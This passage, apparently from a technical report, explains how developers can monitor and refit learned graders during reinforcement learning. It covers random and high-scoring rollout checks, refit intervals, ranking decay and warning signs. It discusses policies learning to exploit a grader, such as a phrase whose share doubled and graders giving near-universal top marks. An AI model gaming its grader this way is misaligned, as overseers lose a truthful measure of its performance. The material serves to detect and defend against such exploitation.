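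A developer should probably split the follow-up budget between a random sample, which shows how the agent is doing overall, and the highest-scoring rollouts, which show what it may be learning to exploit. If the shop can follow up 300 conversations, it could choose 200 at random and 100 from those the grader scored highest. It should calculate its success rate from the random ones only, because the high-scoring ones aren't typical. If a high-scoring conversation has a surprising outcome, the shop should check several similar ones before it changes the grader. It also needs to leave some of the random conversations out when it refits the grader, since a grader will look too accurate on cases it was fitted to.

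No refitting interval suits every system. WMRL refits its curve every few updates, LM2LM added results after 16, 40 and 64 steps, and Ye and Benton retrained their graders every 250 to 800 steps. The need to refit depends on how far the policy has moved since the last fit, so a larger learning rate calls for more frequent refitting. A simple rule is to check a fixed number of random rollouts at regular intervals, and to stop training and refit when the true score falls clearly below its previous level. Ye and Benton used 100 expert judgements every 50 steps for this check when they rewrote the grading instructions. If the outcome is pass or fail and the pass rate is near 50%, 100 cases can reveal a drop of about 15 percentage points but not a drop of five.

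A grader's ranking of proposals can deteriorate before its average score becomes inaccurate. In the LM2LM run without updates, the share of reinforced proposals that were worse than average rose from 18% to 46% by step 64, and the gap between predicted and real rewards grew sharply only after that. The developer should therefore check whether the rollouts that training reinforces are better than the alternatives. If about half of them are worse, the grader gives training no useful direction. Ye and Benton recommend tracking the correlation between proxy and true advantages, but they needed about 1,000 samples to measure it well, and the true score sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive.

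Some warning signs are visible without true scores. One is a sudden rise in the use of a phrase or tactic, as when the NanoChat change more than doubled its share of proposals. Such a rise is a good reason to test that phrase or tactic. Another warning sign is a grader that gives nearly every rollout top marks, as happened in later rounds with Ye and Benton's rewritten instructions.

Late outcomes make all of this harder because even the newest anchor samples for a 90-day outcome come from an old policy, and refitting more often can't change that. The shop could phone a random sample of customers after a week and correct the judge with their answers, then use the 90-day results to check whether those answers predict who stays. It would also have to limit how much the policy changes between those checks, losing some of the speed that made the judge attractive.
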